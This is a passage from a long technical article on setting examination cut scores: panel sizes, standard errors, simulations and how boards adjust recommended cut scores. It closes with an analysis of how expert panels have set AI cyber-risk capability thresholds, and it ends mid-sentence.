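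The final Bookmark cut scores were 216.3 for the larger panel and 218.4 for the smaller. The Angoff cut scores were 214.1 and 204.4, after doubling the smaller panel's figure to put it on the same scale, and would have failed 10.5 and 5.6 per cent of candidates. The 150 items were slightly harder than the full examination, which explains about two points of the gap. Buckendahl and colleagues advised caution about using subsets, partly because the panels' medians differed by more than two standard errors.

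However, they compared the gap with the standard error of one panel's median. They should have used the standard error of the difference, because the difference between two panels' cut scores varies more than either cut score does. The 11-point gap between the medians is only about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, so the two panels might have differed by that much even if they had rated the same items.

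This also helps explain why earlier research was more encouraging. Buckendahl and colleagues cite work by Ferdous and Plake, who took random samples of items from a full-length test and checked whether they reproduced the panel's cut score. Both cut scores came from the same panelists' ratings, so the panel effect cancelled out and only the choice of items could make a difference. The dental study changed the panelists as well. A new panel may not reproduce a cut score even when a subset of items reproduces it almost perfectly with the original panel. *Evaluating the Consistency of Angoff-Based Cut Scores Using Subsets of Items* (Kannan, Sgammato and colleagues, 2015) also studied subsets, using generalizability theory.

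The order of the tasks is another possible source of disagreement. In the accountancy licensing study by Pitoniak, one panel used Direct Consensus in the morning, and the other used it in the afternoon after spending the morning on the Item Cluster method. The two panels' Direct Consensus cut scores were inconsistent, which could reflect a difference between the panelists or the effect of having already judged the examination with another method.

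## How many panelists are enough: projections and simulations

Few organisers can pay for several panels, so most have to decide how many panelists to put on one. In a *Reference Supplement* on language examinations for the Council of Europe, Felianka Kaftandjieva (2004) lists the cut scores that 15 panelists set independently for the same test. They range from 80 to 96, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The 15 panelists can be divided, in the order listed, into three panels of five.

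| Panelists | Mean cut score | Textbook standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 92.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 to 10 | 87.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 to 15 | 87.0 | 1.4 |
| All 15 | 89.0 | 1.4 |

With only five of the 15 panelists, the cut score could have been 87 or 92, depending on which five came. The last five would have had the same standard error as all 15 because they happened to agree. A panel of five therefore can't reliably show whether five was enough. An analyst can judge this better by taking the spread among panelists in larger or earlier studies and projecting it to other panel sizes.

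### Recommended panel sizes

The oldest recommendations are rules of thumb. Livingston and Zieky asked for at least five panelists in 1982. George and colleagues, who used panels of seven and five, looked for support and found no consensus on panel size. Norcini and Shea had suggested 5 to 10 panelists, while Cizek had advised using as many as resources permit. Biddle's range of 7 to 10, which Kaftandjieva also lists, comes from American court cases. It therefore indicates how many panelists an organiser can defend in court, which may differ from the number needed for a precise cut score.

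Other recommendations are based on data. According to Kaftandjieva's summary, Maurer, Alexander and colleagues found in *Methodological and Psychometric Issues in Setting Cutoff Scores Using the Angoff Method* (1991) that ratings need at least 9 to 11 panelists to be adequately reliable. Hurtz and Hertz (1999) used generalizability theory and recommended 10 to 15 panelists, preferably from as many specialisms within the profession as possible.

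Fowell, Fewtrell and McLaughlin (2008), in *Estimating the Minimum Number of Judges Required for Test-centred Standard Setting*, are more explicit about the error they would accept. They analysed panels that had set cut scores for written exam papers at Liverpool's medical school, using the Angoff method for some papers and the related Ebel method for others. The standard errors ranged from 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. They calculated that getting the error below 2 points on a typical paper takes at least 10 panelists using ratings made before discussion, or 6 using ratings made after it, and that adding questions would hardly reduce it.

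The largest number comes from Jaeger's 1991 article. *Insights into the Angoff method* reports that Jaeger called for at least 87 panelists, drawn at random from a large pool of qualified people. The panel's cut score would then have a 95 per cent probability of lying within one test item of the pool's average.

### Why the answers range from 6 to 87

The recommended panel sizes show that Jaeger's panelists did not disagree much more than Liverpool's. An error of at most one item with 95 per cent probability means a standard error of 1/1.96, or 0.51 items. If 87 panelists are just enough to achieve that, the standard deviation of their cut scores is 0.51 × √87, or about 4.8 items. The same calculation for Liverpool's panelists gives a standard deviation of 6.0 to 6.3 percentage points before discussion and 4.5 to 4.9 after it.

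On a 100-item test, where one item is one percentage point, Jaeger's panelists would be about as far apart as Liverpool's were after discussion. The table shows how many panelists a panel needs at each spread to reach different standard errors, assuming the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of panelists.

| Standard error | Liverpool, before discussion | Liverpool, after discussion | Jaeger |
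|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Below 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Below 1 | 37 to 40 | 21 to 24 | 23 |
| 0.51 | about 140 to 150 | about 80 to 90 | 87 |

If Jaeger had accepted a standard error of just under 2 items, he too would have needed only 6 panelists. Nearly all of the gap between 6 and 87 panelists comes from the difference in tolerated error, because cutting the standard error to a quarter requires 16 times as many panelists.

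The 10 to 15 panelists that Hurtz and Hertz recommend fit the same pattern. If panelists differ as much as Liverpool's did before discussion, the standard error is roughly 2.0 points with 10 panelists and 1.6 with 15. In the 1991 article, which Kaftandjieva quotes, Jaeger advised using enough panelists to make the standard error of the cut score small compared with the test's standard error of measurement, without naming a fixed number.

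Fowell and colleagues interpreted the smaller spread after discussion as an improvement in reliability. But conformity among panelists can also reduce the spread, so a panel of 10 is safer than a panel of 6.

All these projections also treat panelists as independent random draws, a condition that Jaeger stated openly, and mostly leave out the panel effect.

### Simulated panels with a known cut score

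Projections estimate how much panels vary, but they cannot measure how far any panel is from the correct cut score. In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Boaz Shulruf and four colleagues simulated panels with a correct cut score fixed in advance. They gave each panelist an accuracy, which determined the size of the panelist's random errors; a stringency, which moved all of the panelist's ratings up or down; and a level of leadership, which determined the panelist's influence in a second round.

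Shulruf and colleagues simulated 4,900 panels, 100 for each combination of seven panel sizes, from 5 to 80 panelists, and seven test lengths, from 5 to 80 items. The correct rating of every item was zero, so items did not differ in difficulty. A panel's cut score was the average of its ratings, and its error was how far that average was from zero.

In every combination, the average cut score did not differ significantly from zero. Larger panels produced averages closer to zero, especially on short tests. With 10 or fewer items, precision improved noticeably up to about 30 panelists, but on longer tests it improved little beyond 15 to 20. The article therefore recommends about 15 panelists for tests of 80 items or more and at least 20 for tests with fewer than 15 items. For clinical examinations, which often have only 10 to 20 stations, it suggests about 30 panelists for 10 stations and at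 least 20 for 15 or more.

Short tests need larger panels because each panelist's errors on individual items average out less. In the constructed example from generalizability theory, panelists differ in severity with a variance of 25, and the residual variance is 150. With five fixed items, one panelist's cut score has an error variance of 25 + 150/5, or 55, and the panel needs 14 members to bring the standard error below 2 points. With 80 items, the variance is about 27, and 7 panelists are enough. Fowell and colleagues probably saw little benefit from adding questions because their exam papers already had enough.

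The figure of 15 is less well supported than the figure of 14 in that calculation. It is roughly where the curve of error against panel size begins to look flat, but any curve that falls with the square root of panel size looks flat toward the right. It isn't based on a stated tolerance, and Shulruf and colleagues used standardised units, so their errors do not translate into examination marks. If panelists' cut scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error is 1.3 points with 15 panelists and 0.6 with 80. Whether that reduction is worth 65 more panelists depends on the examination.

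A panel of 80 would give a more precise cut score than a panel of 15, even if the gain is small. Yet Burr and colleagues cite the simulation study as showing that cut scores are most precise when a panel has 15 members with mixed expertise, and the study's abstract also makes 15 sound like an optimum.

### The simulated second round

The second round made almost no difference. The average distance from the correct cut score was 0.060 in the first round and 0.0613 in the second. With 4,900 panels, even this slight worsening was statistically significant. Shulruf and colleagues concluded that a second round is redundant unless panelists receive test data.

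This conclusion depends on how the simulation represented discussion. Simulated panelists did not explain an item to one another or notice that they had misread it. The second round only reweighted the first-round ratings, giving more weight to panelists with more leadership, which came partly from expertise. Extra weight for experts reduces random error a little, but these experts were also more severe, and unequal weights make any average less precise. A net effect close to zero is therefore not surprising.

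The simulation's result matches that of Clauser, Harik and colleagues, who found no gain in accuracy when real panelists discussed items without data. Their study is the stronger evidence because its panelists could have learned something from the discussion, whereas the simulation assumed they could not.

### Agreement explained 5.1 per cent

Shulruf and colleagues also asked whether panels that agreed more closely were nearer to the correct cut score. After controlling for the numbers of panelists and items, they found a correlation of 0.226 between the spread within a panel and its distance from zero, so spread explained 5.1 per cent of the variance in distance. They treat this as a reason to rethink how organisers compose panels, and recommend diverse panels even though diversity is likely to increase disagreement.

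However, a low correlation would be expected even if the textbook standard error worked perfectly. When independent panelists come from one normal distribution, a panel's mean and standard deviation are statistically independent. A panel that happens to agree closely is then no nearer to the correct cut score, on average, than one that happens to disagree, and the expected correlation is exactly zero. The standard error describes how far such panels miss on average, but it can't be used to tell which panels missed by the most.

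The 5.1 per cent is a good reason not to choose between two similar panels by their agreement. Among the three panels of five at the start of this section, the one with the closest agreement was 2.0 points from the mean of all 15 panelists, while the middle one, with a much larger spread, was 1.2 points away. But the figure doesn't show that spread is uninformative in general. If the panelists for one examination typically differ by 3 points and those for another by 10, panels for the second will usually have larger errors.

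### Did mixed expertise help?

Shulruf and colleagues report that panels of only experts or only non-experts would be less precise than mixed ones. If this is right, it is the article's most frequently useful advice.

They built part of this result into the simulation. Citing earlier studies, they assumed that experts are more stringent. Each panelist's severity was the average of two parts, one of them drawn from a distribution centred on 1 − *A*, where *A* is the size of the panelist's random errors. An expert with *A* = 0 therefore tends to be too severe, and a novice with *A* = 2 tends to be too lenient by the same amount. The correct cut score, zero, lies exactly halfway between them. (The article's table gives *A* an average of 0, but the panels would then have been too severe on average, and the reported results show that they were not. An average of 1 would fit.)

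The choice of the halfway point matters as much as the assumption about experts. Suppose experts would on average set a cut score of 70 and non-experts 60. The table shows how the average error of three large panels depends on which cut score is correct.

| Correct cut score | Experts only | Half and half | Non-experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5 too high | 0 | 5 too low |
| 70 | 0 | 5 too low | 10 too low |
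| 60 | 10 too high | 5 too high | 0 |

The simulation corresponds to the first row. Its results would have favoured panels of experts if the correct cut score had been 70, with the same panelists and the same ratings.

Shulruf and colleagues advise mixing levels of expertise unless there is clear evidence that the experts are not more stringent. This condition does not address whether more stringent experts are right, and the simulation cannot show it. A surgeon may set a higher standard than a generalist because the surgeon has seen how a particular gap in knowledge harms patients. Or the surgeon may have forgotten how hard the material was to learn, in which case less expert colleagues would improve the cut score.

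The analysis by Shulruf and colleagues also fails to separate the effect of a panel's composition from the effect of its size. They drew every panelist independently instead of simulating panels of experts to compare with mixed ones. They then sorted the finished panels into tenths by their average attributes and compared the tenths without adjusting for panel size. But small panels are more likely to have extreme averages. Panels of 5 or 10 should make up about 60 per cent of the most stringent tenth, although they are only 29 per cent of all panels, and panels of 80 should be almost absent from it. Small panels are less precise for other reasons too, so some of the apparent loss of precision in extreme panels is due to their small size.

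Studies of real panelists could show whether experts are too severe, but they need something to compare the ratings with. Maurer and colleagues studied a setting where they could confidently identify experts and non-experts and estimate "true" scores for the items, which let them examine accuracy as well as reliability. They reported that expertise makes a difference. Other work compares groups only by their agreement. Verhoeven, van der Steeg and colleagues (1999) had eight recent graduates judge 146 items from a medical progress test. George and colleagues describe a later comparison in which recent graduates agreed with one another more closely than the item writers did. The graduates' cut score may have been more reproducible without being more accurate.

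### What a built-in truth can show

The results of a simulation depend on its assumptions. A simulation that assumes panelists err independently, with errors that average zero, can show how quickly a panel's error shrinks as panelists are added, how many items are needed for item-level errors to cancel, and how often a panel that agrees is still wrong. These results are useful to an organiser whose panelists resemble the simulated ones.

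The simulation by Shulruf and colleagues does not show that the Angoff method is valid, though they conclude that it is both valid and reliable. Their panels centred on the correct cut score because the panelists' errors averaged zero by design. If they had assumed that every panelist overrated borderline candidates by five points, the same reasoning would have led them to conclude that the method was invalid. They also argue that the match with Hurtz and Hertz on panel size supports their assumptions. But almost any simulation that averages independent panelists would produce a similar curve, whatever it assumed about experts, so the match does not support their advice on expertise.

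They acknowledge that simulated data do not describe natural phenomena, that someone must confirm the results in practice, and that nobody knows the true cut score in real life. Many standard-setting specialists deny that a true cut score exists, but they can still interpret the simulation by treating its zero as the average cut score of everyone who might properly have served on the panel. The results on panel size still hold under that interpretation, and the advice to mix expertise becomes a point about sampling. If the cut score is meant to represent both specialists and generalists, a panel of specialists will miss their joint average, whether or not the specialists know better.

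The simulation also drew each panelist's attributes independently, so no panel had a shift shared by its members, and a large enough panel was almost certain to end up near zero. Adding a panel effect would take one more random number per panel and would strengthen the case for stopping at 15 panelists and spending the rest of the budget on a second panel.

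## How large a standard error is acceptable

An organiser has to decide how much error is acceptable before working out panel size, as the gap between Jaeger's 87 panelists and Liverpool's 10 illustrates. Most published limits compare the standard error of the cut score with the standard error of measurement. The idea is that making the cut score more precise achieves little if the test measures candidates much less precisely.

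### Published limits

The Council of Europe lists the best-known limits in its 2009 manual for linking language examinations to its common scale of proficiency levels. According to the manual, specialists generally agree that the standard error of the cut score must not exceed the standard error of measurement. The manual attributes stricter limits to two articles, half the standard error of measurement to Cohen, Kane and Crooks (1999) and a quarter to Jaeger (1991). In 1987, Norcini and colleagues proposed a limit that doesn't depend on measurement error. They allowed a standard error of two items per hundred, or one item on a 50-item test.

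The half and quarter rules may have been less formal in the original articles than they look in a list. The 1999 article was mainly about something else. In The Bar Examiner, Kane groups it with work on methods in which experts rate candidates' performances and an analyst uses regression to find the test score that matches a barely adequate rating. The passage that Kaftandjieva quotes from Jaeger's article gives no fraction, so a quarter may have been Jaeger's example of a small error rather than a fixed limit.

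### How the two errors combine

Suppose a candidate's score contains a measurement error, the cut score contains a panel's error, and the two are independent. Their variances then add, so the error in the distance between the candidate's score and the cut score is

$$SE_{combined} = \sqrt{SEM^2 + SE_{cut}^2}$$

where *SEM* is the standard error of measurement. The table shows how much the panel's error adds to the measurement error that would exist anyway.

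| Standard error of the cut score | Increase in combined error |
|---|---|
| Equal to the standard error of measurement | 41% |
| Half of it | 12% |
| A quarter of it | 3% |

The argument for the half rule is that the two errors are squared before they are added, so the smaller one adds little to the combined error. Reducing the standard error of the cut score from half the test's standard error of measurement to a quarter takes four times as many independent panelists and lowers the combined error by only about 8 per cent.

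Oddly, these rules allow a larger error on less reliable tests. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability), where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from measurement error. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, a test with a reliability of 0.90 has a standard error of measurement of 3.2, and the half rule allows the cut score an error of 1.6. With a reliability of 0.75, the limit rises to 2.5. A cut score with a standard error of 2.4 would therefore meet the rule only on the less reliable test.

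### The effect on pass rates

A more serious objection is that the formula describes one candidate at a time, but an error in the cut score affects all candidates in the same direction.

In an invented examination, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.75. The cut score is 60, with a standard error of 2.4, about the same as in the constructed example with five panelists and 50 fixed items. This meets the half rule, and the combined error is only 11 per cent larger than measurement error alone. The failure rate is much less stable, rising from about 11 to 22 per cent as the cut score moves from one standard error below 60 to one standard error above it.

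| Cut score | Distance from 60 | Failure rate | Failures per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.2 | 2 standard errors lower | 7% | 69 |
| 57.6 | 1 standard error lower | 11% | 107 |
| 60.0 | none | 16% | 159 |
| 62.4 | 1 standard error higher | 22% | 224 |
| 64.8 | 2 standard errors higher | 30% | 302 |

Twice as many candidates fail with a cut score of 62.4 as with one of 57.6, and about a third of equally good panels would set a cut score outside that range.

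Measurement error also leads to many wrong pass/fail decisions, but these mostly cancel out in the total number of failures. If 1,000 candidates took an equivalent test again, about 136 would get a different result. Roughly 68 would go from pass to fail and 68 from fail to pass, so the failure rate would hardly change. With the candidates' abilities held fixed, measurement error gives the number of failures a standard deviation of only about 8, whereas an error of one standard error in the cut score changes the number of failures by between 50 and 65. With 10,000 candidates, the standard deviation grows to only about 26, while the change due to the cut score grows to between 500 and 650.

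The change in the failure rate also depends on how many candidates score near the cut score, which none of the published limits takes into account. If the cut score in this example were 70, in the middle of the distribution, moving it by one standard error would change the failure rate by about 9.5 percentage points instead of 5 or 6.

A board that cares about pass rates could start from the change in pass rate it is willing to accept. Around a cut score of 60, each point changes the failure rate by about 2.4 percentage points. To limit the change from one standard error to 2 percentage points, the board needs a standard error of about 0.8, which requires about 40 independent panelists like those in the constructed example. Five would satisfy the half rule. The better limit depends on how the results are used. A candidate who wants to know how far to trust one result near the cut score can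 reasonably look at the combined error, but a ministry that compares this year's pass rate with last year's cannot.

### The half rule on a real examination

The ratio rules were hard to meet on the School Certificate tests in New South Wales because the tests were so reliable. MacCann and Stanley report average reliabilities of 0.92 for English and 0.96 for mathematics, which imply a standard error of measurement of a little over 4 marks in both subjects. Dividing their two estimates of the standard error of each cut score by this figure gives the following ratios.

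| Band | English, over years | English, textbook | Mathematics, over years | Mathematics, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (highest) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Judged by the variation over years, five of the ten cut scores meet the half rule and only one meets the quarter rule. One exceeds even the most lenient limit. By the textbook formula, three meet the half rule and none meets the quarter rule. These were experienced teachers with intensive training and published examples of student work, so strict limits may be out of reach for many ordinary panels. (The courses whose panelists all ended on the same cut score would have met any limit.)

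The ratios would also change with a different standard error of measurement, which isn't the same at every score. On a test of *n* items, a simple estimate for a person with *x* correct answers is

$$SEM(x) = \sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n-1}}$$

On a 100-item test, this gives a standard error of measurement of 5.0 items at a score of 50 and 3.0 at a score of 90, so the half rule allows a standard error in the cut score of 2.5 items at 50 and 1.5 at 90. The Council of Europe notes that the rule becomes stricter as the cut score moves away from the middle of the scale.

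Whether a panel meets the half rule can depend on the formula used for the test's standard error of measurement. Nelson (2007), in *Some Issues Related to the Use of Cut Scores*, gave the example of a 70-item test with a cut score of 49. The usual single estimate for the whole test was 3.32. At the cut score, the simple formula, which is appropriate if the items are a random sample from a pool, gave 3.86. A version corrected for items chosen to match a specification gave 3.47. A panel whose cut score had a standard error of 1.8 items would meet the half rule with the simple formula but not with the other two.

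Both errors also have to be on the same scale. A Bookmark study produces a cut score on an ability scale, where equal intervals don't always correspond to equal numbers of score points. In the Council of Europe's example of a 50-item test, an interval of 0.2 on the ability scale covers 0.7 score points among weak candidates and 2.7 near the middle.

### What the profession asks organisers to report

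The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* set no maximum for the standard error of a cut score. The 1999 edition calls for both of the standard errors described earlier. Nelson quotes two more of its provisions. One calls for the percentage of test takers who would be classified the same way on two applications of a test, and the other for the reliability of decisions about credentials. Nelson estimated that percentage at between 78 and 92 for nine licensing and certification examinations. These estimates hold the cut score fixed, so they can be high even if another panel's cut score would have failed twice as many people.

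NCME, one of the three organisations behind the guidelines, presents the 2014 edition as current on its *Testing Standards* page. That edition calls for clear documentation of the rationale and procedures behind a cut score. Its commentary also calls for an estimate, whenever feasible, of how much the cut score would vary with a comparable panel. In June 2024, the three organisations appointed a committee to revise the edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

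In the United States, organisations that certify professionals have a separate set of accreditation standards. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, list what a report to the board may cover under those standards. Their list includes the number and qualifications of the panelists, departures from the planned process, the effect on the pass rate, and the risk of passing unqualified candidates weighed against the risk of failing qualified ones. It does not include the standard error of the cut score, although they discuss that elsewhere as a possible reason for adjusting a recommendation.

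### Adjusting a recommended cut score

Fabrey and colleagues accept that a board's adjustment to a panel's recommendation may be arbitrary, in the sense that nobody can prove it correct, but they want a clear rationale for it. They suggest that either standard error could provide one, and advise boards to discuss the implications with a measurement specialist.

The two errors support different arguments. In the invented examination, one standard error of the cut score either way gives a range from 57.6 to 62.4. Another panel could easily have recommended any score in that range, so a board that picks one is not really overruling its experts. Fabrey and colleagues note that a board may want to see the pass rate for each cut score in the recommended range before deciding.

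Moving the cut score by one standard error of measurement, to 55 or 65, needs a different justification. Even if 60 is exactly right, a candidate whose true level is 60 will fail about half the time. Lowering the cut score protects such candidates from bad luck, but it also passes more people who fall short of the standard. People easily confuse these arguments. Risr, for example, says the main use of the standard error of measurement in its examination software is to put a confidence interval around the cut score, but that interval doesn't show what another panel would have recommended.

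Neither standard error indicates which way to move. That depends on which mistake costs more. If passing an unqualified candidate costs *C*<sub>pass</sub> and failing a qualified one costs *C*<sub>fail</sub>, a board that wants to minimise the expected cost should pass a candidate only when

$$P(\text{qualified}) > \frac{C_{pass}}{C_{pass} + C_{fail}}$$

Suppose licensing an unqualified surgeon does four times as much harm as rejecting a qualified one. Candidates should then pass only if they are at least 80 per cent likely to be qualified. If every level of ability were equally common, the combined error of 5.5 points would put the cut score at 64.7, and 30 per cent of candidates would fail. If rejecting a qualified candidate did four times as much harm instead, the cut score would be 55.3 and 7 per cent would fail.

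Real candidates' abilities are not evenly spread. With a mean of 70, someone who scores 60 has probably had bad luck, and allowing for this lowers the two cut scores to about 62 and 51. The difference is still in the same direction, and the main difficulty is still that a board has to decide how many times worse one mistake is than the other. Moving the cut score by one standard error implies such a ratio without stating it. If ability were evenly spread, a shift of one combined standard error would treat one mistake as about five times as serious as the other.

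A board can also look at how often each kind of mistake occurs. The Council of Europe's manual gives an example with 1,000 language students and three levels. Measurement error placed about 18 per cent of the students below their true level and only 2 per cent above it. The manual recommends recalculating such figures with different cut scores. Lower cut scores would reduce the 18 per cent and increase the 2 per cent, which might suit a language course but not an examination for interpreters.

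Unlimited resits also favour a higher cut score, because they make it less harmful to fail a qualified candidate and easier for an unqualified one to pass. In the invented examination, a candidate whose true level is 55 has a 16 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of three.

A single cut score may serve two conflicting purposes. In *A System of Performance Standards*, D'Brot imagines an American state that uses one test both to signal readiness for college and to decide who graduates from school. A cut score that 40 per cent of students reach may be a sensible signal of readiness, but as a graduation requirement it would prevent most students from graduating. Adjusting the cut score by standard errors cannot resolve that conflict, and D'Brot suggests that the state consider additional cut scores for the different purposes.

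*Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, a short article on rasch.org, argues against leaving such changes to calculation. It says a board that lowers a cut score should ask what content it no longer expects candidates to master, and whether it can accept that loss. These questions are a useful check on an adjustment of one or two standard errors, which can look like a technical correction even when it removes a substantial part of what the panel thought necessary.

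A board that adjusts a cut score may also be correcting for a concern that the panel has already acted on. D'Brot warns that panelists who worry about the consequences for schools or teachers may lower their own recommendations and try to persuade the rest of the group to do the same. If the board then subtracts a standard error to protect the same people, the cut score ends up lower than either the panel or the board would have chosen alone. D'Brot recommends telling panelists in advance that a separate policy review will deal with consequences, so that they can concentrate on what students at each level should know.

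## Expert panels that have judged AI capabilities

When a board moves an examination's cut score by one standard error, it uses an error already estimated from a panel's ratings. Outsiders have much less information for estimating the error of an AI capability threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as they stood in July. They concluded that companies had produced the thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

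### Thresholds in words

Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. Most described their thresholds in words. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is help sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI has two levels. A model reaches the lower if, for example, it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and the higher if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. Anthropic's February 2026 framework has no cyber threshold, and the previous version said the exact threshold was not yet clear.

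In Kane's terms, these are performance standards without passing scores. Someone still has to decide which test result counts as "severe scale", and two evaluation teams could decide differently. Anterola and colleagues note that one model could reach OpenAI's lower level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI describes what a model can do and Google DeepMind describes the harm that would follow.

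None of the quoted cyber thresholds comes with a panel size, a number of rounds or a standard error. The companies may have consulted panels without publishing the results, so some developers may have these figures. But readers can't tell from the quoted wording how much a threshold would have changed if a different group of experts had set it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under its checklist, developers would report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how uncertain the model's score is, and how closely human graders agreed. The checklist does not cover who chose the decisive result or how much that choice might vary. The testing profession's 1985 guidelines had the same omission.

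Anterola and colleagues suggest common minimum thresholds instead. Their lowest threshold for cyberattacks uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model crosses it when its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed computing budget and a number of trials set in advance. They prefer this yes/no boundary partly because any particular success rate, such as 5 per cent, would have to be defended.

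To stop one lucky run from putting a model over the threshold, they require the lower limit of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This safeguard has no effect, because a single success always puts that limit above zero. With one success in ten trials, for example, the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval is about 0.25 per cent. A model that completes the attack in 5 per cent of attempts would therefore cross the threshold in about 40 per cent of ten-trial evaluations and 92 per cent of fifty-trial ones. Choosing the number of trials is in effect a judgment about how capable is too capable, the kind of judgment the yes/no boundary was meant to avoid.

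Their model of the harm behind the threshold also depends on judgment. They describe its values as their own illustrative assumptions and say a mature version should replace these assumptions with estimates from structured panels and other evidence. Only a few such panels have published anything that can be analysed.

### Two groups in one workshop

The most useful data come from a small pilot study in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group with help from an AI model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company. They all started from the same figure of 25 per cent, which professional forecasters had given for a group without AI.

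The organisers described the AI model by the hardest task it could reliably solve from Cybench, a set of 40 security tasks. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. The panelists judged five tasks in order, from one that took humans 7 minutes to one that took 330. This procedure combines the ordered booklet of the Bookmark method with the probabilities of the Angoff method.

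For each task, panelists had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate alone, five minutes to discuss it in their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The organisers formed two groups to keep the discussions manageable. They separated colleagues from the same organisation and put people from the public and private sectors in each group. Both groups received the same material and followed the same steps, so they can be treated as two very small replicated panels, although replication was not the purpose.

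Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted. Two then could not attend, and two more left after the first hour. Murray and colleagues excluded another two who had misunderstood the question. This left five people with estimates for all the tasks, three in group A and two in group B. The original article plots the groups' final means. The spreads and gaps in the table, and the thresholds after it, are calculated here from the five people's printed estimates. All figures except the times are in percentage points, with the value before discussion given first and the value after discussion second.

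| Task | Fastest human time | Group A mean | Group A standard deviation | Group B mean | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 minutes | 30.7, then 28.0 | 4.0, then 0 | 25.3, then 25.5 | 5.4, then 2.5 |
| 2 | 42 minutes | 44.0, then 41.7 | 10.1, then 5.8 | 28.5, then 27.5 | 15.5, then 14.2 |
| 3 | 123 minutes | 40.0, then 39.0 | 10.0, then 6.6 | 30.0, then 30.0 | 10.0, then 9.0 |
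| 4 | 244 minutes | 51.7, then 58.3 | 10.4, then 2.9 | 33.5, then 33.0 | 18.2, then 25.3 |
| 5 | 330 minutes | 70.0, then 71.7 | 5.0, then 2.9 | 37.5, then 38.0 | 32.5, then 33.7 |

Discussion brought the estimates of group A's members closer together on every task. On task 4, one member's estimate rose from 40 to 55 per cent and another's from 55 to 60, while the third's stayed at 60, so the group's mean rose by almost 7 points. Group B's mean hardly changed, which left the two groups further apart even though the members within each group agreed more closely. Group B's two members gave identical final estimates on four of the five tasks.

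After discussion, these groups converged slightly on the three easier tasks and diverged on the two harder ones. If discussion mainly corrected errors, separate panels should converge. Murray and colleagues attribute the difference to the arguments each group adopted. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve hard problems. Group B reasoned that the puzzles are isolated, whereas a real operation involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Both arguments are sensible, and a third group might have adopted either.

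The spread within a group does not reflect the gap between groups. On task 5, the textbook standard error after discussion is 1.7 points for group A and zero for group B, whereas the gap between the groups implies a standard error of about 24 points for a single group. That estimate is extremely imprecise because it rests on two groups, but under the usual assumption of normality even the lower end of its 95 per cent interval is about 11 points.

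The same data give a rough value for *r*, the correlation between members of one group, which cannot be estimated from a single panel. On task 4, *r* is about 0.65 before discussion and 0.98 after. At 0.98, group A's three members provide about as much information as one independent panelist. Because the data cover only five people in two groups, these values illustrate the problem but are not reliable estimates for other panels.

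### The same judgments as a threshold

The panelists estimated probabilities and did not set a threshold, but anyone who chooses a limit on that probability can derive a threshold from their estimates. If a developer decides that a model needs further safeguards once it would raise the attacker's chance of success to 35 per cent, the cut score is the task difficulty at which a group's average estimate reaches 35 per cent.

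Group A's final mean was 28.0 per cent at 7 minutes and 41.7 at 42 minutes. Drawing a straight line between those points puts the threshold at

$$7 + 35 \times \frac{35 - 28.0}{41.7 - 28.0} \approx 25 \text{ minutes}$$

The same calculation for group B, between tasks 4 and 5, gives about 278 minutes. Using the logarithm of time instead changes the two thresholds only slightly, to about 18 and 275 minutes. The discussion of each task also had little effect on the thresholds, because the first estimates imply 18 and 276 minutes.

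The groups' thresholds also differ widely at other limits. At 30 per cent, the threshold is 12 minutes for group A and 123 minutes for group B. At 40 per cent, it is 38 minutes for group A, and group B has none because its estimates never reached 40 per cent.

Because of this disagreement, the answer to whether leading models needed safeguards would have depended, for most of 2025, on which group the developer had asked. In a December 2024 test by the American and British AI safety institutes, cited by Murray and colleagues, models including OpenAI's o1 reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken humans up to 32 minutes, but few harder ones. Those models would probably have crossed group A's threshold already. Late in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved only 14 per cent of the tasks that had taken humans more than 90 minutes, well short of group B's threshold, according to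 Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. By July 2026 the disagreement no longer mattered for this benchmark, which Anterola and colleagues set aside as saturated because the best score was about 93 per cent.

Pooling the groups would also have left the threshold uncertain. The average estimate of all five panelists reaches the 35 per cent limit at 38 minutes, but it is only 36.0 per cent at task 2 and 35.4 per cent at task 3. If every estimate had been 1.5 percentage points lower, the threshold would have risen to 133 minutes. Giving equal weight to each group instead of each person would have put it at 128 minutes.

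The reason is that the threshold depends on how steeply the estimates rise with difficulty. For small errors,

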